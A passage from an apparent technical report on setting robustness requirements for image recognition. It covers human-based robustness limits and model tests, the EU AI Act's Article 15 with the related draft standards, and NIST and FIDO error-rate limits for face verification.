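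They then sorted the pairs into bands by visual-change score, smoothed the results, and tested whether people did worse in each band than on the originals. The limit is the score at which the drop becomes statistically significant. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment, with four of the changes, on CIFAR-10, a collection of much lower-resolution pictures.

| Change | ImageNet: answers stay correct | ImageNet: answers stay the same | CIFAR-10: answers stay correct | CIFAR-10: answers stay the same |
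|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the study gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead of 0.87, so anyone reusing the figures should go back to the published data.)

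The limits range from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur, which suggests that the score does not measure exactly what matters for recognition. People could still spot a car when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures, presumably because the car's rough shape and setting remained visible. The score therefore works as a scale within one kind of change, but 0.8 in frost and 0.8 in colour jitter are not equally hard, and a new kind of change generally needs a new experiment.

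The contrast figures for ImageNet are odd because people started to change their answers at 0.28 but did not become less accurate until 0.77. Either new correct answers offset their new mistakes between those two levels, or one of the estimates is wrong.

Another weakness is that the limits depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose people are 95% accurate on the originals. With 250 independent answers in a band, a drop of about 3 percentage points is statistically significant, but with 25 answers the drop must be about 11 points. A smaller experiment therefore tends to detect the decline later, which sets a higher limit and a stricter requirement for the machine. It would be better to decide in advance what drop matters, say 2 points, and estimate where people reach it.

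### Checking a model

To check a model, software draws random batches of test pictures, alters each one within the limit, and compares the model's accuracy before and after. Hu and colleagues call the difference the reliability distance. A distance of zero means the model just meets the target, and a positive distance means it falls short.

Their worked case is ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, with 200 batches of 50 pictures. The model was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy versions, so the distance is 0.0045. The standard deviation, which comes from the variation between batches, is 0.0061. For 95% confidence that the true distance is zero or less, the measured distance plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero:

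0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails on prediction-preservation, where the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

However, a model that did as well on noisy pictures as on clean ones would fail too, because 0 + 1.645 × 0.0061 is about 0.010. With this much variation, a model can pass only by doing about one percentage point better on the noisy pictures. ResNet50 would need an accuracy of 100.53%, which is impossible. A model with fewer errors would vary somewhat less between batches, but it would still have very little room to pass.

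The test would be more sensible if it used larger batches and allowed a small loss. The variation shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so batches of 5,000 pictures would cut the margin from 0.010 to about 0.001. Medical researchers allow a small loss when they test whether a new drug is "not worse" than an old one by more than a stated amount. Freiesleben and Grote's definition includes this tolerance, which Hu and colleagues in effect set to zero. If the buyer accepted a loss of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would pass. The buyer should apply such a tolerance to each band of severity rather than to the average.

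### Thirteen models

Hu and colleagues checked 13 models, and none met the requirements at 95% confidence. Several ImageNet models had slightly negative distances on prediction-preservation, meaning they did better than the target, but they still did not pass. The researchers take these near misses as a sign that the requirements are achievable.

The accuracy of the models trained on ImageNet fell by roughly half a percentage point or less, so the strictness of the test probably explains much of their failure. The CIFAR-10 models had more serious problems. One of them, RLAT, lost 8 points when the contrast changed.

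The rankings also differed from those of ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The most convincing case is RLATAugMixNoJSD, a CIFAR-10 model, under JPEG compression. It came second of seven on the benchmark and on correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation, where it kept 93.7% of its answers against a target of 99.9%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this shortfall. Other differences in rank look like chance. Under Gaussian noise, the most accurate ImageNet model fell to fifth of six on prediction-preservation, but it trailed the top model by only about 0.1 percentage points, much less than the standard deviation of 0.45 points in the ResNet50 check.

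Part of the disagreement comes from the range of severities in ImageNet-C, which stops short of what people can tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but exceeds it for brightness. The benchmark can therefore penalise a model for failing on pictures that people can't recognise either, and miss failures on noisy pictures that people recognise easily.

### How far the limits carry over

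The limits in the table apply to one yes-or-no question about cars, which the researchers chose to fit their budget. It is easier to tell a blurred car from a blurred dog than from a blurred van. For a harbour authority that wants to distinguish a small boat from a buoy, people's limits would probably be lower.

Hu and colleagues state that their data are specific to the task, the type of picture and the kind of change. For example, their limit for JPEG compression is 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10. However, they argue that the limits hold for new pictures of the same type, because the curves of human accuracy for two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, matched the curve for the full set. This is weak evidence, because each subset is a large part of the full set. Testing new pictures with new participants would have been better.

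A new experiment at least takes much less time than labelling a training set. The researchers estimate 1,000 seconds of viewing per change, against about 600,000 seconds for the labelling, though the 1,000 seconds exclude the time people take to answer. Their later work gives a more realistic figure of about five and a half hours for 2,000 images, with five participants per image.

Limits based on average accuracy also hide large differences between pictures. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), people chose from ten options to identify 500 images in which an object's structure competed with other visual content, and they were right 69.8% of the time. Each image received about five judgements, which were all correct for 188 images and all wrong for 31. If a harbour authority and its provider disagree about whether the service should have caught a particular boat, showing that picture to a few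 people might settle the matter, which an average limit cannot do.

### From labels to locations

Many services also report where an object is, and a car-or-not-car experiment does not cover that. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to object detection by splitting it into two subtasks, finding an object and then naming it. The probabilities multiply:

P(right location and right label) = P(right location) × P(right label, given the location)

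Precision splits in the same way, so the researchers can test people and models on each subtask separately. Participants draw a box around an object in one task and name an object already in a box in the other. The limit for detection is the lower of the two subtask limits. If people could locate objects in frost up to a score of 0.8 but name them only up to 0.7, the combined requirement would stop at 0.7. *Reliability Requirements*, a supplementary page by the same team, proves that a model that meets both requirements also meets the combined one. The reverse may not hold, since a model can make up for naming objects poorly by locating them well.

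Separate requirements for locating and naming objects help diagnose a detector's weaknesses. Two detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, at finding people in a standard collection of photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a model satisfies a requirement, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second detector's provider would know to work on naming. Splitting the task also lets researchers reuse human results when they move on to tracing each object's outline, which can cut experiment time by a third. So far, though, *Human Experiment*, the team's description of its data collection, covers only frost and brightness.

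### The full range of severity

Five of the six researchers behind the 2022 study dropped the single cut-off in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions, again after 200 milliseconds but with 16 categories to choose from. They then plotted accuracy against the visual-change score, from 0 to 1, for people and for each model. The main index is

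1 − (area by which people lead the model) ÷ (area under the people's curve)

The index equals 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every severity. A companion index separately measures how far the model outperforms people, so that a strong result at one severity does not offset a weak result at another.

For a standard ResNet-50 on images corrupted with frost, the index was 0.52. The model's accuracy averaged 43% over the whole range of severities, compared with about 81% for people, based on the published figures. After the researchers retrained it on a set of around 12,000 corrupted images, its accuracy rose to 57.5% and the index to 0.69. For glass blur, the index rose from 0.57 to 0.77. A provider can use the human curve to see at which severities more training is worthwhile, though in these cases a large gap remained between the model and people.

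None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise, but the best three were more accurate than people once the score passed 0.85, where people's accuracy was falling quickly. Three models also matched or beat people at keeping their answers the same. The gaps were largest for blur.

The study also found that people responded almost identically to four kinds of noise, and to five kinds of blur, so testing people on one kind in each family can stand in for testing them on the others. The same shortcut would be risky for models, most of which did better relative to people on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. A provider could use the same human limit across a family but should still test its model on each kind.

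### People and newer models

Models compared more favourably with people in a recent study by Li and colleagues, which tested 19 people on LAION-C's artificial distortions in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the experiments above, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best models still matched or beat the best participants on most distortions, and were far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object. People did better on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

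The two results do not strictly contradict each other. The studies used different corruptions and models, and Li and colleagues compared the best model with the best person, while the other study used an average of many people online. But it is no longer safe to assume that current models cannot meet a human-based limit.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, offer a remedy for the visual-change score's main flaw, that the same value can mean different difficulty for different changes. They define severity directly by how much people's accuracy drops:

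severity score = (mean on distorted pictures − mean on undistorted pictures) ÷ standard deviation on undistorted pictures

where the means are of accuracies on a logarithmic (log-odds) scale. A score of −2 then means the same loss for noise as for blur. Applied to existing data on 65 combinations of distortion and strength, the scores fell into four groups. In the hardest group people were only guessing, which makes it a poor basis for any requirement modelled on human sight. Models usually beat people on the easiest pictures, while people were often ahead under strong blur. The drawback is that someone has to test people on every combination, and the existing data had only four participants for each.

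"Human level" also varies greatly with the task. Two 2026 tests measured how well models see a whole in its parts. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, people scored 71.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 81.2%. In *GestaltBench*, people averaged 66.7% on a set of 60 items, while none of three vision-language models exceeded 30%. Only seven people took part in the second test, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A contract that asks for "human-level recognition" without naming the task would be almost meaningless.

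A model as accurate as people may still fail on different pictures than they do. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that 17 classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people make mistakes on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, and got values between 0 and 0.4. This matters for supervision because harbour staff will expect the service to miss a boat they can hardly see themselves, and may double-check, but have no reason to do so when a picture looks clear to them. Prediction-preservation helps a little, because it exposes answers that flip under changes people would ignore.

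### Where human sight is the wrong standard

For some uses, a requirement based on what people can recognise is too weak. An authority may buy a camera system because its lookouts cannot see boats in thick fog, and a requirement that stops where human sight fails would leave out the conditions it cares about most. The same problem arises with driving at night, and vehicle rules instead specify collisions that a car must avoid. Where models can already outperform people, as in heavy noise, a human limit also gives the provider no reason to improve further.

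This requirement is too strict for other uses. The owner of a photo library loses little if a car under heavy frost gets no tag, and may not want to pay for a model that loses no accuracy up to a score of 0.84. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for machines to match, but keep it as the standard so that people and machines are compared fairly. That is a good reason in a scientific study, but a buyer has more reason to consider the consequences of each error.

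The viewing time in an experiment should also match the time people have for the task. A fifth of a second is a plausible approximation of a driver's glance, but someone comparing a passport photograph with a face can take much longer and would probably tolerate more blur.

With these adjustments, the harbour authority could use the idea without the visual-change score. It could show its lookouts pictures taken in natural fog, with and without boats, and record the visibility in metres at which they begin to miss boats. The requirement drafted earlier assumed a lower limit of 100 metres. If the lookouts still found every boat at 70 metres, the authority would have good grounds to require the same of the service.

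## The EU AI Act and its draft standards for computer vision

IEEE 3129 and the human-sight method are voluntary. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal duty for some image recognition services, but it doesn't set a pass mark either. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which each provider has to work out for its own product. Technical standards are supposed to explain how, but most are late, and work on the robustness standard has only just begun.

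### Which uses are high-risk

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people at a distance and managing road traffic. Annex I lists product-safety laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The laws in Section A, such as the one on medical devices, apply alongside the Act. Those in Section B, such as the vehicle rules, are to include matching requirements of their own.

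| Use of image recognition | Position under the Act | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a person in a crowd by face | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Checking a face against that person's own passport | Excluded from the Annex III entry on biometrics | Not on that ground |
| Spotting hazards for road traffic control | Annex III, if a safety component | From 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting disease in medical images | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 |
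| Detecting pedestrians in front of a car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Stopping a machine when a hand comes too close | Annex I, Section B since July 2026 | Not directly; machinery rules are to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| Tagging holiday photographs | Not high-risk | Never |

The first two rows could involve the same face-matching software. This is a problem for services offered through an API, because the seller may not intend any high-risk use. Under Article 25, a customer who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The customer then needs evidence of robustness that perhaps only the seller has, and should agree on access to it in the contract.

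"Safety component" used to be a loose term. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, ties it to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety have no such function, so a camera that rejects scratched bottle caps would normally fall outside the definition. However, the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so providers will probably keep arguing about borderline cases.

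The harbour authority's boat detector is probably not high-risk, because the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not shipping. A similar camera system that detects stopped vehicles in a road tunnel would probably be high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent collisions.

### What Article 15 requires

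AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, reproduces Article 15 in full in a guide for providers. The article requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13, not Article 15, requires the instructions to give the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect it.

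The Act divides what this report calls robustness into two duties. Article 15(4) covers fog, dirty lenses and failed cameras, and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples. A provider can partly meet the cybersecurity duty through its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, as far as that declaration covers the same requirements.

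Article 8 limits the duty to be "as resilient as possible" by tying all these requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Read literally, the phrase would have no limit, because a tunnel operator could always add another camera. Because the state of the art advances, the level considered appropriate should rise without any change to the law. The weakness is that someone has to establish the state of the art for each task, such as detecting a stopped car in smoke. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help, but does not require it to set levels.

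### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. In July 2026, the European Union moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus, citing late standards as one reason. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce the standards. The two bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

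Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act also set a final compliance date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The exemption suits a mass-produced device better than a cloud service, whose provider may replace the model several times a year. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change, which will determine whether many recognition services remain exempt.

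### From intended purpose to a number

The Act requires the provider to set a pass mark and prescribes a process for doing so, but it does not say what the mark should be. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks of the intended purpose, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand.

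For the tunnel cameras, the calculation might go as follows, with invented figures. The intended purpose is to alert staff to any stationary vehicle. A missed vehicle can cause a crash, while a false alarm closes a lane and, if it happens often, teaches staff to ignore the system. The provider therefore needs two metrics, the share of stopped vehicles missed and the number of false alarms per camera per day. Suppose that 200 vehicles a year stop in the tunnel, that patrols and phone calls reveal 90% of those the cameras miss, and that the operator accepts at most one unnoticed vehicle a year. If *m* is the cameras' miss rate, then

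200 × *m* × 0.1 ≤ 1, so *m* ≤ 5%

By the rule of three, the provider could support this limit with about 60 independent stoppages and no misses. But this number depends heavily on the backup. If patrols and calls revealed only half of the missed vehicles, the limit would fall to 1% and the test would need about 300 stoppages. Smoke could easily have this effect, since it obscures the view of drivers as well as cameras. The provider should therefore do the calculation separately for smoke.

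The provider then tests the system, declares the results in the instructions and carries out a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law. Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems, including the tunnel cameras, do this check themselves. The provider would set the pass mark, run the test and judge the result, and an authority might not look at the documents until something went wrong.

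Providers of biometric systems, however, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, meaning European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. A system that complies with a harmonised standard is also presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. If the standards are late, these providers face extra costs as well as uncertainty.

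Products under Section A of Annex I go through the assessment required by their own product law. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where that product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### The draft on computer vision metrics

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial Intelligence* (prEN 18281, 2026) covers how to measure the accuracy of computer vision systems. A companion draft, prEN 18288, describes the tasks these systems perform, such as classifying an object or tracking it through a video. For each task, prEN 18281 specifies which metrics are suitable and how to compute them. It defines about 40 metrics, on the ground that no single one suits every task.

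Some of its rules would prevent mistakes described earlier. Where one class is much rarer than another, the draft requires a correction such as balanced accuracy. For the harbour, this is the average of two shares: the boats that the service finds, and the empty pictures in which it correctly reports nothing. Raising the threshold from 55 to 80 increased ordinary accuracy from 94% to 95.2%, although the service missed twice as many boats. Balanced accuracy moves in the opposite direction:

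at 55: (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5%

at 80: (80% + 99%) / 2 = 89.5%

A service that never reported a boat would score 50%, compared with 80% for ordinary accuracy.

Other metrics in the draft need more care. Average precision, a common score for object detectors, combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) over a series of thresholds:

AP = Σₙ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

With only the harbour's two thresholds, this gives 0.80 × 0.952 + 0.10 × 0.818, or about 0.84. Average precision is a recognised metric and is useful for comparing models, but if a provider declared only this figure, the harbour authority could not work out how many boats the service would miss at the threshold in use.

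Expected calibration error is less familiar and probably deserves more attention. It measures how far a service's confidence differs from its accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a service is about 85% confident in each of 100 answers on foggy pictures but gets only 60 right. The error in that band is 0.25, and a confidence threshold of 80% lets through all 40 mistakes. A provider that found this in fog but not in clear weather would know that the threshold needed work as well as the model.

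According to the draft's scope, its metrics are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not on their own guarantee stable performance in every setting. They can feed into a robustness assessment, for example if a tester computes balanced accuracy once on clear pictures and again on foggy ones, but the draft leaves the method for such an assessment to other documents. Of the six parts of a complete requirement, the draft largely settles the task and metric, and it gives advice on test data that represent real operating conditions. It leaves open the changes, their severity and the pass mark.

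The text is also unfinished in places. Its description of one tracking metric still refers to "X key types of errors", where the X is evidently a placeholder for a number. Some corrections may not be made before publication, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that accelerated AI drafts can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The comments are then left for the next version.

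### A robustness standard still to come

For robustness, prEN 18281 refers readers to prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series on trustworthy AI. That reference is out of date because Part 2 now covers transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing by Germany's standards body, still has the old title "Accuracy and robustness" but describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an EU standards project's listing, has the new title "Transparency". Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of both projects. The Commission's original request listed accuracy and robustness separately, which may explain the split.

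| Document | Subject | Status in the latest listings, June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in October 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Metrics for computer vision | Public enquiry since March 2026; publication forecast for 3 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Under way, no draft listed |
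| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Under way, no draft listed |

The robustness standard may well come too late for the first group of providers. Part 2 will have taken about 16 months to get from the start date that DIN now lists to a dated draft. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear in December 2027, when Article 15 begins to apply to Annex III systems. The final text and its citation in the Official Journal would come later. The committee might finish Part 5 faster if it can reuse work from the old Part 2. The Commission can also issue its own specifications, and the Omnibus calls on it to have supporting measures ready in time.

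Part 5 may not contain many numbers either. DIN described the old Part 2 as high-level requirements for all sectors, with a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. The published scope of the new Part 4 covers requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector" and does not mention such a method. If Part 5 follows the same pattern, a tunnel provider could comply with it and still have to choose its own miss rate.

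### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series adds

International standards already cover some of the missing method. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, which nearly all current image recognition uses. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of existing assessment methods, grouped into statistical methods, formal methods (which use mathematical proof) and empirical methods (which rely on trials and expert judgement).

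Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. AESIA's guide gives an example of a property they can address: if a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a car, it must give the same label to every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. A formal proof would cover all of these rotations, where a statistical test would try only some. But the proof would apply only to that photograph, and a tunnel camera will capture millions of others. Such proofs also generally require access to the model itself, which API customers do not have.

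ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3, covers statistical methods and is the most useful of the three for a recognition service. It requires the organisation to describe where the system will operate, list the disturbances it should withstand and set thresholds, with written reasons, before the assessment. The simplest method measures performance in normal and disturbed conditions and compares the drop with the threshold. As the comparison of ResNet-50 with AlexNet showed, a limit on the drop alone can favour the worse model, so the provider should also set a minimum level of performance in disturbed conditions, such as the limit calculated from the risk assessment.

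In other respects, the draft goes further than IEEE 3129. Testers must also examine meaningful combinations of disturbances, so a provider could not test dusk and fog separately and ignore foggy evenings. The draft also allows separate collections of normal and disturbed pictures, so testers can use pictures taken in natural fog, which have no fog-free versions. After launch, the organisation must regularly collect new data from use and repeat the test with the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher.

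Under the draft, human intervention can also make a system robust. A tunnel camera might detect that smoke has made its images unusable and alert the staff, who then close the tunnel or send a patrol. The test would then measure how reliably the camera detects unusable images. In rare and severe conditions, this is often a more realistic goal than detecting objects accurately, and it fits the fail-safe plans mentioned in Article 15.

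Part 3's only guidance on the pass mark, however, is that it should reflect the task, the use, the context and existing good practice. Compliance with an ISO/IEC standard also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the European standards bodies adopt the standard and the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

### AESIA's advice in the meantime

AESIA wrote its non-binding guide for providers who cannot wait for the standards. Because the guide dates from December 2025, it still names prEN 18229-2 as the future foundation for assessing robustness. In its six-step method, the provider sets robustness goals and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, compares the results with the goals, interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider returns to an earlier step.

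This last step is the weak point. AESIA lets a provider that falls short add goals or other measures, rethink the experiments, or change how it collects the data. Revising the test is sensible during development, because a bad result sometimes comes from a bad test. But a provider that keeps revising the test will eventually pass, whether or not the system has improved. A provider can avoid this by keeping a final set of pictures that nobody has used during development, setting the pass mark before using them, and reporting the first result.

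AESIA gives the provider full responsibility for the thresholds and suggests no values. Its two worked examples, a system that detects false reports and one that recommends staff for promotion, do not involve images. In the first, the provider replaces 5% of the words in a report at random and checks whether the classification changes, paying most attention to true reports that the system would dismiss as false. An image service could run a similar test with small changes in brightness or focus, and separately count the changes that cause a miss.

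The guide is more specific about what providers should do after the sale. It advises them to give customers a dashboard of robustness metrics and a way to report deterioration. If a system no longer meets its documented level and the provider cannot fix it, the provider should correct the documentation and notify customers. For a service whose model changes often, these measures may help customers more than the test before launch.

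### Should each sector have its own standard?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that publishing more general standards will not solve the problem. In their view, the relevant disturbances and the right tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model, so a standard written for all systems has to stay abstract. Providers must then guess what an authority will accept, and some will choose whichever tests are easiest to pass. Their main example is the earlier comparison of two disease detectors that needed entirely different tests.

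Tamponi and colleagues also appeal to the Commission's request to the standards bodies, in which it asks for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to the system's purpose. The Commission's research service, the JRC, takes a different position in a 2024 brief. By their summary, the JRC wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, yet also expects the general ones to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

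Under the proposed solution, general standards would define shared terms and principles. Below them, standards for each domain would list the disturbances that matter, their causes and ways to reduce them. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, thresholds and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions between official revisions. For tunnel cameras, these documents might list smoke, headlight glare, dirt and vibration, and recommend a test for each.

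The main argument against fixed numbers in a general law is that they would fit few uses and soon be out of date. The Act covers recruitment software as well as tunnel cameras, and even among cameras the tolerable miss rate depends on what other safeguards exist. In the tunnel example, the tolerable rate changed from 5% to 1% when only the quality of the backup changed. Tamponi and colleagues themselves cite evidence that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Most of the standards requested in 2023 were still unfinished in October 2026. A number that was demanding when legislators chose it could become easy to meet, and nobody would have a reason to exceed it. The Act's term "appropriate", read together with the state of the art, at least allows the requirement to tighten.

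This argument seems right against putting numbers into Article 15, but Tamponi and colleagues do not propose that. It is weaker against sector standards, which committees can revise without new legislation and which need not set a single number. A standard for tunnel cameras could prescribe the smoke test and how to derive the miss rate, and let the result depend on each tunnel's traffic and backup. Authorities could then check the provider's reasoning, and buyers could compare products on the same test.

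The stronger objection to the layered plan is practical. The committees have missed two deadlines while writing mostly general standards, and dozens of sector documents would need experts who are in short supply. A repository open to suggestions from providers could also fill with tests that their own products pass, unless someone independent selects them. Tamponi and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not study providers who tried to follow general standards and failed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

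Developments since their November 2025 paper partly match what it argued for. prEN 18281 organises metrics by task, which adds a layer between the general and the specific, but it covers only metrics. The Omnibus goes further for products under Annex I by calling on the Commission to request standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of each product law. That request does not cover the uses in Annex III, so the tunnel provider can expect less specific guidance, even though its duties begin eight months before those for Annex I products.

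## Face verification for remote identity checks

A person who opens a bank account from home often photographs a passport and then takes a selfie. A face verification service compares the two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person. The AI Act's biometrics entry excludes such checks, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that works to reduce reliance on passwords, have published numeric pass marks for them, and both assume that some users will try to cheat.

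### Three rates

The service gives each pair of faces a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches the decision threshold. It can make two kinds of mistake:

False match rate = pairs of different people accepted ÷ all pairs of different people

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person rejected ÷ all pairs of the same person

Face verification is one-to-one matching. A watchlist search compares one face with many, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the list.

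FIDO uses similar rates called false accept and false reject, which count whole transactions. A transaction can include several attempts, for example if the app asks the user to move to better light. If a service allows *k* attempts and they are independent, then

false accept rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᵏ ≈ *k* × false match rate

If a system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and allows three attempts, an impostor gets in about once in 3,300 transactions. The extra attempts also lower the false reject rate for genuine users. A requirement should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

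Both rates for impostors cover only those who show the camera their own face. In a presentation attack, the impostor instead shows the victim's face in a photograph, on a screen or as a mask. The third rate, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of these attacks that the complete system accepts. To be accepted, the fake must match the victim's passport photo and pass any check that a live person is present.

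### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a bank tests a service on 1,000,000 pairs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person, with these invented results:

| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 80 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 90 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 250 | 2.5% |

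NIST allows a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. Of these three thresholds, only 80 meets both limits.

If 50,000 genuine customers apply each month, raising the threshold from 80 to 90 increases monthly rejections of these customers from 400 to 1,250. If 500 impostors also apply each month with stolen passports and their own faces, the stricter threshold reduces expected false matches from one every 20 months to one every 17 years. Few banks would turn away 850 more genuine customers a month to get that reduction in false matches.

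If the 500 impostors instead hold up photographs or videos of their victims, NIST's 7% limit for such attacks would let in up to 35 of them a month. That limit is 700 times the one for false matches. A stricter matching threshold would hardly help, because a good picture of the victim matches the passport well. The bank needs a better check for a live person, but that check also rejects some genuine users.

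### The published limits

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set rules for services that check identities for US federal agencies. Its biometric limits apply only if the service compares faces or other biometrics automatically, and applicants can prove who they are in other ways, such as with a code sent by post. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) cover two voluntary certification programmes, one for face verification against an identity document and one for biometric components, such as the face or fingerprint sensor that unlocks a phone.

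| | NIST | FIDO face verification, Level 1 | FIDO face verification, Level 2 | FIDO components, by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches or accepts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-matches or rejects | 1% | 7% | 7% for a photographed document, 5% for a chip image | 7% or 5% |
| Attacks accepted | Below 7% | 7% for each attack type, 4% overall | 7% for each attack type, 4% overall | 15% or 7% for each attack type |
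| People in the matching test | Not specified | 25 | 100 | 25 or 245 |
| People in the attack test | Not specified | 15 | 15 | 15 |

(For components, FIDO's summary table and running text disagree about which levels have the stricter false accept limit. The figures here follow the table, which fits the number of people tested.)

A FIDO certificate does not show that a service meets NIST's limits. Even at Level 2, FIDO tests against a limit of 1 false accept in 3,000, and its limit for false rejects is several times NIST's limit for false non-matches. The comparison is inexact because FIDO measures errors per transaction and requires the top of the confidence interval for each error rate to be below its limit.

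At Level 1, the vendor must also document a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 from its own tests with at least 245 people. This makes the level stricter than it looks, but the evidence is weaker than a laboratory result. Under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), the laboratory treats such claims as checklist items and is not meant to analyse them comprehensively. The laboratory's own test, with 25 people, could hardly disprove a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000.

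### Where the numbers come from

FIDO's limits for matching closely follow what a test of affordable size can show. The FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence, at which the rule of three becomes a rule of 1.61, because ln 0.2 is about −1.61. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs. If the service makes no false accepts among them, the upper limit is

1.61 / 4,950 = 0.0325%, or just under 1 in 3,000

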